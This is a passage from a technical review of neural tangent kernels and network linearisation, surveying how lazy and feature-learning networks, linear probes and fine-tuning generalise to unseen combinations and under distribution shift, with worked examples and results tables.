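A similar mechanism explains why only rich networks generalised to the held-out region in *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds*. The task was a circular version of XOR, in which each input consists of the sines and cosines of two angles, and the correct output depends only on the signs of the sines. Rich networks learned to ignore the cosines, whereas lazy networks mixed all four numbers at random. Angles of 30° and 150° have the same sine, so held-out inputs can match training inputs once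 the cosines are ignored.

### Tasks that both kinds of model can solve in principle

Even when adding values is the right approach, a fixed kernel can get the amounts wrong. Lippl and Stachenfeld gave nine symbols the values −4 to 4 and asked for the sum of two of them. The training pairs always included at least one symbol from a small set. The kernel fits these pairs partly by memorising each one as a whole, and that part of the answer is missing on a new pair. Its prediction is therefore the correct sum multiplied by

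m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S)

where p is the number of symbols in the small set and S is the share of the representation that encodes each component separately. This holds when the values in the set average zero. The table takes S = 0.4, so the remaining 0.2 encodes the pair as a whole.

| Values in the small set | Kernel's multiplier | ReLU networks that learned features |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | Predictions also too small |
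| −4 and 4 | 0.80 | Correct |
| −2 and 2 | 0.80 | Correct between −2 and 2, but not outside |

It makes no difference to the kernel whether a new value lies inside or outside the range of the small set, but it made a large difference to the rich networks. The two kinds of model can therefore differ even on a task that suits fixed features.

Fixed features can also do better. In another task, a context cue determines which of two features gives the label. Lippl and Stachenfeld removed every input in which the first feature indicated category 2 and the second indicated category 1. The cue alone predicted two-thirds of the labels in the remaining data but was always wrong on the held-out inputs. ReLU networks trained in the rich regime relied on this shortcut and failed. Kernels that strongly encoded pairs of components generalised perfectly, while others scored 0%. The kernels' success depended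 on the choice of depth and activation function, so this result does not compare a network with its own linearisation.

Larger image networks made the same kinds of errors that the theory predicts for kernels. The sums they output were too small, and the missing quadrant in the context task pushed their accuracy below chance. The formula for m did not predict the convolutional networks' errors exactly. Their tangent kernel also changed substantially in training, so a full network can make the same kind of mistake as a fixed kernel even outside the lazy regime.

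### Initial weights in transformers

Initial weight scale also affects composition in transformers. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, used four symbols that stand for adding 5, adding 1, subtracting 2 and subtracting 8. Each input contains a number followed by two of these symbols, along with irrelevant numbers, and the model must apply both operations in turn. They trained the model on 14 of the 16 ordered pairs and tested it on the other two, which combine subtracting 2 with subtracting 8.

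The initial weights of a layer with n inputs were drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation n^(−γ), so a larger γ means smaller weights. With n = 400, the standard deviation is 0.30 at γ = 0.2, 0.05 at γ = 0.5 and 0.008 at γ = 0.8. Common defaults are close to γ = 0.5.

Zhang and colleagues fixed weight decay, a penalty on large weights, at 0.01 and varied γ. At γ = 0.2, the models did poorly on both familiar and new pairs. At 0.5, they handled new examples of familiar pairs but not the new pairs. At 0.8, they did well on both. Good composition therefore needed initial weights well below the default. The researchers found that stronger weight decay also helped.

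The benefit also appeared in other tasks. On COGS, a test of sentence understanding, models with either small or large initial weights exceeded 99% accuracy in distribution with 20,000 training examples, but those with small initial weights and strong weight decay did much better on new kinds of sentences. In an addition task, the training set left out every sum of two numbers between 400 and 600. Models with small initial weights were generally accurate on the missing sums, while those with large initial weights weren't.

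*Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions* (2024), an earlier version of the study, tested whether models would combine the separate operations or copy an exception seen in training. In the exception, a pair of operations that should have subtracted 10 subtracted 6 instead. Given the same pair in reverse order, which was not in the training set, models with small initial weights subtracted 10, as the separate operations imply. Models with larger initial weights subtracted 6, as in the exception.

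The large-weight runs probably weren't lazy, so these results shouldn't be read as a comparison of rich and lazy training. Zhang and colleagues found that the neurons' weights lined up strongly in a few shared directions in the models that composed well, and hardly at all in those with the largest initial weights. This weak alignment is consistent with lazy training but doesn't establish it. Zhang and colleagues didn't report whether the tangent kernel stayed constant, or compare any transformer with its linearisation.

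Weight decay makes laziness even less likely, because it keeps changing the weights after the model has fitted the data. *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (2026) describes how two-layer ReLU networks with large initial weights first fit the data quickly, then their weights shrink, and finally their neurons line up, so a run that starts out lazy can end with learned features.

A newer experiment is also evidence against making the initial weights as small as possible. In *Critical Windows of Complexity Control*, Ali (2026) trained small transformers on eight operations that each rearrange 16 symbols, with 45 of the 64 ordered pairs of operations in the training set. Ali varied the scale of the initial weights by multiplying the default by different factors. Without weight decay, accuracy on new pairs was only 13–17% at every scale, which Ali treats as chance. With suitable weight decay,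 accuracy peaked at 90% with a factor of 0.8. At 1.1, all 12 random seeds reached at least 84%, while at 0.5 only 8 of 12 exceeded 50%.

The timing of weight decay mattered even more. Applied throughout training, it gave 91% accuracy on new pairs. Ali could match this with a stronger penalty applied for only a quarter of training, but accuracy stayed at 15% if that quarter came at the very start. Starting the penalty 100 steps later, in a run of 20,000, raised accuracy to 61%. So the scale of the initial weights doesn't by itself determine whether a transformer learns to compose, and we can't infer from these experiments how its linearisation would do.

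### Which properties of the task matter

Full and linearised networks are most likely to agree when the function their shared architecture favours also fits the training data. ReLU networks favour functions that are linear in each direction from the origin, and for many Boolean tasks the favoured functions are low-degree. Both models can succeed if the correct rule has that form and the training data determine its details. Otherwise, both can fail in similar ways, and learning features may not help much.

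Linearised and full networks are more likely to differ when the correct answer requires treating different inputs as equivalent. A fixed kernel can do this only if its similarities already reflect the equivalence, as the transformer kernel's did for unseen symbols. A rich network can learn the equivalence, but it needs enough overlapping examples. The same-class task included chains of such examples, such as A paired with B and B paired with C. The two-bit task has the same logical form, but it has only one item of each class in each position, so the other examples provide no information about the missing pair.

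More examples of the same combinations don't supply this overlap. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained ResNet-50 networks on images that varied in two properties, such as shape and colour. More images of familiar combinations didn't improve accuracy on new ones, but a greater variety of property values and combinations did. With enough variety, the networks learned to represent an image as the sum of one part for each property. Uselis and colleagues proved that, once a representation has this form, two combinations for each value are enough to generalise to all the others.

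When the training data contain a shortcut, learned features can make the full network generalise worse than the linearised one. In the context task, for example, the cue predicted most training labels but was wrong on every held-out input. To predict which model will do better on unseen combinations, we therefore need to know which rules fit the training data and which of them each model learns most easily.

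## Whether it matters where the network is linearised: random or pretrained weights

A linearised network gets its features from the gradients at its starting weights, and these features stay fixed during training. If the starting weights are random, the features depend only on the architecture and on chance. Pretraining, meaning earlier training on other data, gives the linearised network features that also reflect what the network learned from that data.

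The regression formula keeps its form, but it now uses the pretrained network's output and the tangent kernel at the pretrained weights.

*NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features* argues that lazy models can't transfer, assuming that training on the first task leaves the kernel unchanged. That assumption is false if a full network learned the first task. Linearising at pretrained weights also improves the output for inputs with zero similarity to the new training data. The linearised model gives these inputs the pretrained network's output, which may well be sensible, whereas a model linearised at random weights gives them a random output.

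### Linearising partway through training

In *Deep learning versus kernel learning* (2020), Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues measured how long a network must train before its linearisation becomes competitive. They trained a ResNet20 normally on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 for some number of epochs (passes through the data), linearised it at the weights it had reached, and trained only the linearised network from there. Linearising after 3 or 4 epochs cut the test error to a third or less of the error from linearising at random weights. Linearising after 30 to 90 epochs matched the test error of 200 epochs of ordinary training.

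Better features may explain only part of this. A network linearised at epoch 90 already classifies many images correctly, so the linear stage has fewer errors left to correct. Fort and colleagues also stopped the linear stage where test error was lowest, which slightly overstates its accuracy.

To check whether large learning rates explained the full network's advantage, they continued ordinary training at a very low rate instead of linearising. The full network still did better than the linearised one, but only if the switch came in the first few epochs. The kernel changed fastest in those epochs, then kept changing at a slow, steady rate. Two copies of a network that split this early and saw the data in different orders could end up at solutions with a region of high error between them, while copies that split later stayed in the same low-error region.

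All the test images were in distribution. A linearisation taken late in training might still fail on unusual inputs, because a small change in the weights can cause a large error there, as it did in the one-weight model sin(wx) at x = 10.

Goldwaser and Ge (2022), in *Understanding Sparse Feature Updates in Deep Networks using Iterative Linearisation*, measured how often the features need updating. Their method trains the linearised network for T steps, linearises the full network again at the resulting weights, and repeats. Setting T = 1 gives ordinary gradient descent, and an infinite T gives the usual linearised network.

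A small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 with data augmentation reached 82.3% accuracy with T = 1 and 81.4% with T = 5 million. Across the experiments, 8 to 12 feature updates were enough to come close to ordinary training, which makes hundreds of thousands. Networks whose features were never updated did clearly worse, and their accuracy improved more slowly as the training set grew.

A few updates can still change the features a lot, because the weights may move far between updates. Goldwaser and Ge therefore trained linear classifiers on the hidden layers to see how useful the features had become. With T = 5 million, the accuracy of these classifiers rose more slowly than in ordinary training and levelled off at a lower value. The final first-layer filters looked like those from about 10% of the way through an ordinary run. So this network needed some feature learning, but much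 less than ordinary training produces. The same procedure could show how many updates a particular distribution shift requires, though they tested only on ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

### Linear probes and full fine-tuning under shift

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a pretrained network on a new task. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared fine-tuning all the weights with training only a linear probe on the pretrained features. They chose the settings for each method using in-distribution data, then tested both on ten distribution shifts. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

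| Training data and shifted test | Fine-tuned, in distribution | Probe, in distribution | Fine-tuned, shifted | Probe, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, tested on STL | 97.3 | 91.8 | 82.4 | 85.1 |
| CIFAR-10, tested on CIFAR-10.1 | 97.3 | 91.8 | 92.3 | 82.7 |
| Entity-30 | 93.6 | 90.6 | 60.7 | 63.2 |
| Living-17 | 97.1 | 96.5 | 77.8 | 82.2 |
| DomainNet | 84.5 | 89.4 | 55.5 | 79.7 |
| Satellite images (FMoW) | 56.5 | 49.1 | 32.0 | 36.6 |
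| ImageNet, tested on ImageNetV2 | 81.7 | 79.7 | 71.5 | 69.7 |
| ImageNet, tested on ImageNet-R | 81.7 | 79.7 | 52.4 | 70.6 |
| ImageNet, tested on ImageNet-Sketch | 81.7 | 79.7 | 40.5 | 46.4 |
| ImageNet, tested on ImageNet-A | 81.7 | 79.7 | 27.8 | 45.7 |

STL is another collection of small photographs. Living-17 and Entity-30 test networks on new subtypes of each class, such as polar bears after training on black bears. For DomainNet, the networks were trained on sketches and tested on photographs, clip art and paintings. For the satellite data, they were trained on images of North America and tested on images of Africa and Europe.

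On average, fine-tuning was about 2 points better than the probe in distribution (85.1% against 82.9%) and 7 points worse out of distribution (59.3% against 66.2%). Most of the 7-point gap came from DomainNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. Over the other seven shifts, the probe's average lead was only about 1.2 points.

Fine-tuning did better on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, which are attempts to reproduce the original test sets. Miller and colleagues found that when models' accuracies on reproduced test sets are plotted against their in-distribution accuracies, the points lie close to a single rising line, so the model that is more accurate in distribution should also do better on the reproduced set. On most of the larger shifts, the method with the higher in-distribution accuracy did worse, so the two methods can't lie on the same rising line there.

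Fine-tuning still did worse than the probe when stopped earlier. It averaged 61.3% and the probe 67.1%, even when Kumar and colleagues used the shifted test data to choose the stopping point and learning rate.

### How fine-tuning distorts features

Kumar and colleagues explain the result with a two-layer linear network, f(x) = v · Bx. The pretrained matrix B turns the input into features, and the new output weights v, called the head, combine them. Under squared loss, a gradient step on a training input x changes B by a multiple of v xᵀ, so Bu never changes if the direction u is perpendicular to every training input. Fine-tuning adjusts the head to suit features that have changed along the training directions, and the adjusted head then combines the unchanged features in the perpendicular directions incorrectly.

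Suppose the correct output is x₁ + x₂, but x₂ is always 0 in training. The model is v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), and pretraining has found the ideal feature, b₁ = b₂ = 1. The model fits the training data whenever vb₁ = 1. A linear probe changes only v, so it reaches v = 1 and is correct on all inputs. Fine-tuning from v = 0 changes both v and b₁. With very small steps, b₁² − v² stays at 1, so training ends at v = 0.79 and b₁ = 1.27. Since b₂ is still 1, the model predicts x₁ + 0.79x₂, which is correct on the training inputs but wrong whenever x₂ isn't zero.

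We can also work out what the full linearisation learns in this example. The table gives each method's learned coefficient for x₂, which should be 1.

| Starting value of v | Linear probe | Full fine-tuning | Full linearisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.79 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.82 | 1.80 |

In the linearised model, a change in b₁ affects the output in proportion to the starting value of v. When v starts at 0, changing b₁ has no effect on the output, so the linearised model is the same as the probe. When v starts at 2, training makes most of the correction by changing b₁ and leaves v close to 2, much as fine-tuning does.

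So the probe's success doesn't show that linearised networks succeed in general. Kumar and colleagues mention the tangent-kernel regime only as a possible extension of their theory.

Their main theorem gives a lower bound on fine-tuning's error outside the span of the training inputs. The bound holds at every moment of training, so early stopping doesn't help. In the example with v starting at 0, v climbs to 0.79 and never reaches 1. As the pretrained features approach the ideal ones, the probe's out-of-distribution error becomes negligible compared with fine-tuning's. If the features are imperfect, though, fine-tuning does better in distribution, because the probe can't correct them.

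The theory also suggests a remedy: train a linear probe first, then fine-tune the whole network from the probe's solution. In the example, this means starting at v = 1, where the model already fits and fine-tuning causes no distortion. On the real datasets, the two-step method averaged 85.7% in distribution and 68.9% out of distribution, better than either method alone on both. It needed no shifted training data, unlike the last-layer retraining of Kirichenko and colleagues, which used images where the shortcut no longer worked.

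The probe has an advantage only when the pretrained features are good. When Kumar and colleagues used an older pretraining method with weaker features on Living-17, fine-tuning scored 96% in distribution and 71% after the shift, while the probe scored 92% and 66%.

They also measured how far fine-tuning moved the features on Living-17. The average distance was 0.0188 for in-distribution images and 0.0167 for shifted ones. The shifted images' features moved less, as predicted, but only slightly, whereas in the theory they stay fixed in every direction outside the training span. The success of the two-step method, which moved both sets of features about 20 times less, is better evidence for the explanation.

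### Fine-tuning CLIP in its tangent space

In *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) tested the full linearisation at pretrained weights. They used three sizes of the image half of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. They fine-tuned each size on eight separate tasks, including recognising cars, textures, traffic signs and handwritten digits.

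When the weights from ordinary fine-tuning were put into the linear expansion around the pretrained weights, accuracy fell well below the full network's, so ordinary fine-tuning had moved the weights beyond the region where the linear approximation holds. Training the linearised network directly brought its accuracy close to the full network's on most tasks, though the full network was consistently ahead. The gap was smaller for larger models.

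Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also repeated the experiment from random weights. Average accuracy on the eight tasks was 48.5% for the smallest full network and 27.8% for its linearisation, a much wider gap than from pretrained weights. For the largest model, the linearisation did better, with 24.8% against 18.0% for the full network. They used the same setup as for fine-tuning, with only 2,000 training steps and no search for better settings, so these low scores may be poor evidence about networks properly trained from scratch.

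They were mainly interested in combining tasks. The change in weights from fine-tuning on one task is called a task vector. Multiplying all eight task vectors by a common factor and adding them to the pretrained weights gives one network for all eight tasks. Subtracting a single task vector is meant to make the network forget that task. The table gives average accuracy in per cent for three sizes of vision transformer (ViT).

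| Test | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight tasks, before fine-tuning | 48.4 | 55.2 | 64.4 |
| Eight tasks, sum of full-network updates | 71.4 | 75.5 | 85.1 |
| Eight tasks, sum of linearised updates | 76.5 | 81.3 | 88.5 |
| Task to forget, full-network update subtracted | 24.0 | 19.2 | 18.0 |
| Task to forget, linearised update subtracted | 10.9 | 11.3 | 7.9 |

The linearised networks were 3 to 6 points better at combining tasks, though slightly worse at each task alone. They also forgot more of the unwanted task. After forgetting, accuracy on ImageNet, the control, was nearly the same for both methods, partly because the researchers set the size of the subtraction so that each network kept at least 95% of its original ImageNet accuracy.

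Linearity helps because it removes one source of interference. If the weights move by τ₁ + τ₂, the second-order term in the full network's output is

½ τ₁ᵀHτ₁ + ½ τ₂ᵀHτ₂ + τ₁ᵀHτ₂

where H is the Hessian at the input. The last part appears only when both updates are present, and neither task's training controlled it. The linearised network has no such term, so each task vector contributes exactly what it would alone.

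That contribution must still be close to zero on the other tasks' images. By the regression formula, it is a sum of kernel values between those images and the training images. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that the pretrained kernel's eigenfunctions used for the satellite task were much stronger on satellite images than on images of cars. At random weights, this separation was considerably weaker, and adding task vectors left accuracy near chance for both full and linearised networks.

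The type of pretraining also affected the result. With a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet labels rather than captions, the linearised updates interfered less with each other, but the full network was still more accurate after combining tasks because it was better at each task individually.

These experiments test each update on images unlike its own training images, which is a kind of out-of-distribution test. But an update for traffic signs isn't meant to improve texture classification, and at best it leaves the pretrained network's predictions on textures unchanged. Under the shifts that Kumar and colleagues studied, an update has to carry over to the new images, so one that leaves the predictions on them unchanged has no benefit there.

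### Small weight changes with large effects elsewhere

Pretrained networks often move only a short distance during fine-tuning. *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, by Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, proves that this doesn't guarantee unchanged behaviour on other inputs. The paper defines spillover as the change that fine-tuning causes in a network's outputs on another distribution of inputs.

For a linearised network, the argument takes a few lines. Let Δ be the movement of the weights and G the average of ∇f(x) ∇f(x)ᵀ over the other inputs, with gradients at the pretrained weights. The average squared change in output there is ΔᵀGΔ. Gradient descent can move only along combinations of the training examples' gradients. Suppose that for every such direction, ΔᵀGΔ is at least γ²‖Δ‖². If fitting the new labels requires output changes r, and σ is the most that a unit movement of the weights can change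 the training outputs, then ‖Δ‖ is at least ‖r‖/σ. Therefore

average squared change elsewhere ≥ γ²‖r‖²/σ²

Suppose there is one training example, its gradient has length 10, and its output must rise by 1. The weights then move by 0.1. If this movement affects other outputs half as strongly, their root-mean-square change is 0.5. Doubling every gradient would halve the movement to 0.05, but the other outputs would still change by 0.5.

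Awasthi and colleagues extend this bound, with a smaller constant, to full networks that stay close to the lazy regime during fine-tuning. Their proof also shows that, at the same final weights, the average squared difference between a full network and its linearisation on the other distribution is at most β²‖Δ‖⁴/3, where β measures how quickly the gradients change on inputs from that distribution. Halving the weight change ‖Δ‖ divides this bound by 16. This is an out-of-distribution guarantee for linearisation at pretrained weights, but it requires β to be modest on the new distribution, which measurements on the fine-tuning data can't establish.

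A penalty on weight movement doesn't solve the problem. Gradient descent on the linearised network already finds the closest weights that fit the new labels, so a penalty can reduce movement further only by fitting those labels less well. In experiments with a small model with one attention layer, the penalty greatly reduced movement, but spillover remained large when γ was large.

Another experiment seemed to show that spillover can be greater for inputs further from the fine-tuning data. The test distribution was moved away by increasing its variance, which makes the inputs larger. In a linear model, the change in output grows in proportion to the size of the input, so spillover was bound to increase. This result does refute the idea that distance alone protects against spillover, but distance could have a different effect when inputs become unfamiliar without becoming larger.

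The bound uses the least affected direction, so it gets weaker as the number of fine-tuning examples grows. Spillover can also be helpful. An example would be training on black bears that improves a network's answers on polar bears. Awasthi and colleagues suggest their result may explain why language models fine-tuned on narrow data sometimes change their behaviour on unrelated questions, but they tested only small models on synthetic data.

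To reduce spillover in linearised fine-tuning, *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) uses a curvature matrix for the other tasks to penalise weight changes in directions that affect them. The need for such a penalty confirms that linearising a network doesn't by itself prevent spillover.

### What pretraining has to provide

Pretrained features help under a shift only if they are useful ones. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* makes this precise for diagonal linear networks. In one lazy limit, fine-tuning finds the perfect fit that minimises

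b₁²/|c₁| + b₂²/|c₂| + …

where cᵢ is the coefficient that pretraining gave to feature i, and bᵢ is its coefficient after fine-tuning. Features that mattered in pretraining are cheap to use again.

In the earlier example, the shortcut is twice the core feature in training, and lazy training from equal weights predicted 0.2 instead of 1 on the test input without the shortcut. If pretraining gave the core feature a coefficient of 0.9 and the shortcut 0.1, lazy fine-tuning predicts 0.69 on that input. With the two coefficients swapped, it predicts 0.03, which is worse than starting from equal weights. Linearising at pretrained weights can therefore make a network more or less dependent on a shortcut, depending on which features were useful for the pretraining task.

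If the initial weights are very large, pretraining is itself lazy, and fine-tuning behaves as though the network had never been pretrained. According to the theory, a full network can't have the strongest preference both for reusing pretrained features and for solutions that use few features. The best compromise depends on how much the pretraining and fine-tuning tasks have in common.

*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* tests these ideas on a ResNet pretrained on 98 classes of CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned on the other two, with fifty random choices of classes. Larger initial weights before pretraining lowered accuracy after fine-tuning, as predicted, and making the earlier layers' weights smaller than the last layers' raised it. The test images came from the same distribution as the fine-tuning images, so the experiment doesn't show how these choices affect robustness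 to distribution shift.

For language models, *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) proves an upper bound on the distance between a fine-tuned model and its linearised approximation, and uses the bound to justify predicting fine-tuning performance from the tangent kernel. The approach adds a regularisation term to keep fine-tuning close to linear, so the result doesn't cover every way of fine-tuning a language model. The paper also cites earlier work that found linear behaviour in some cases of language-model fine-tuning but not in others.

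### The kernel of a fully trained network

Kernel regression with the tangent kernel from the end of training might approximate the function a network learned, even if the network's weights moved far from where they started. *Finding Features in Neural Networks with the Empirical NTK*, an online post from October 2025, calls this the empirical NTK hypothesis. According to the post, the hypothesis has held in some tests, but nobody knows in general when it holds.

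The post starts from the hypothesis and looks for known features in the final kernel. One test case was a network trained on modular addition, addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock. Such networks represent each number by sines and cosines at a few frequencies. The kernel's eigenvalues dropped sharply after the first few groups, and the eigenvectors before each drop matched these sines and cosines. Changes in the eigenvalues during training also tracked grokking. Lin later found a similar match in a one-layer transformer, where the frequencies varied with the random seed.

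These results show that the final kernel contains the learned features, but they don't show that it reproduces the network's predictions. On the artificial CIFAR-10 task of Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, a linear model with the final kernel was less accurate than the full network even in distribution.

If the hypothesis holds under a particular shift, we could use the final kernel to work out why a trained network makes the mistakes it does. We could repeat the kernel check for shortcuts from the lion-in-snow example, using the features the network learned. But we would have to train the full network first to get the kernel, so the check would help to explain the network's behaviour but not to predict it.
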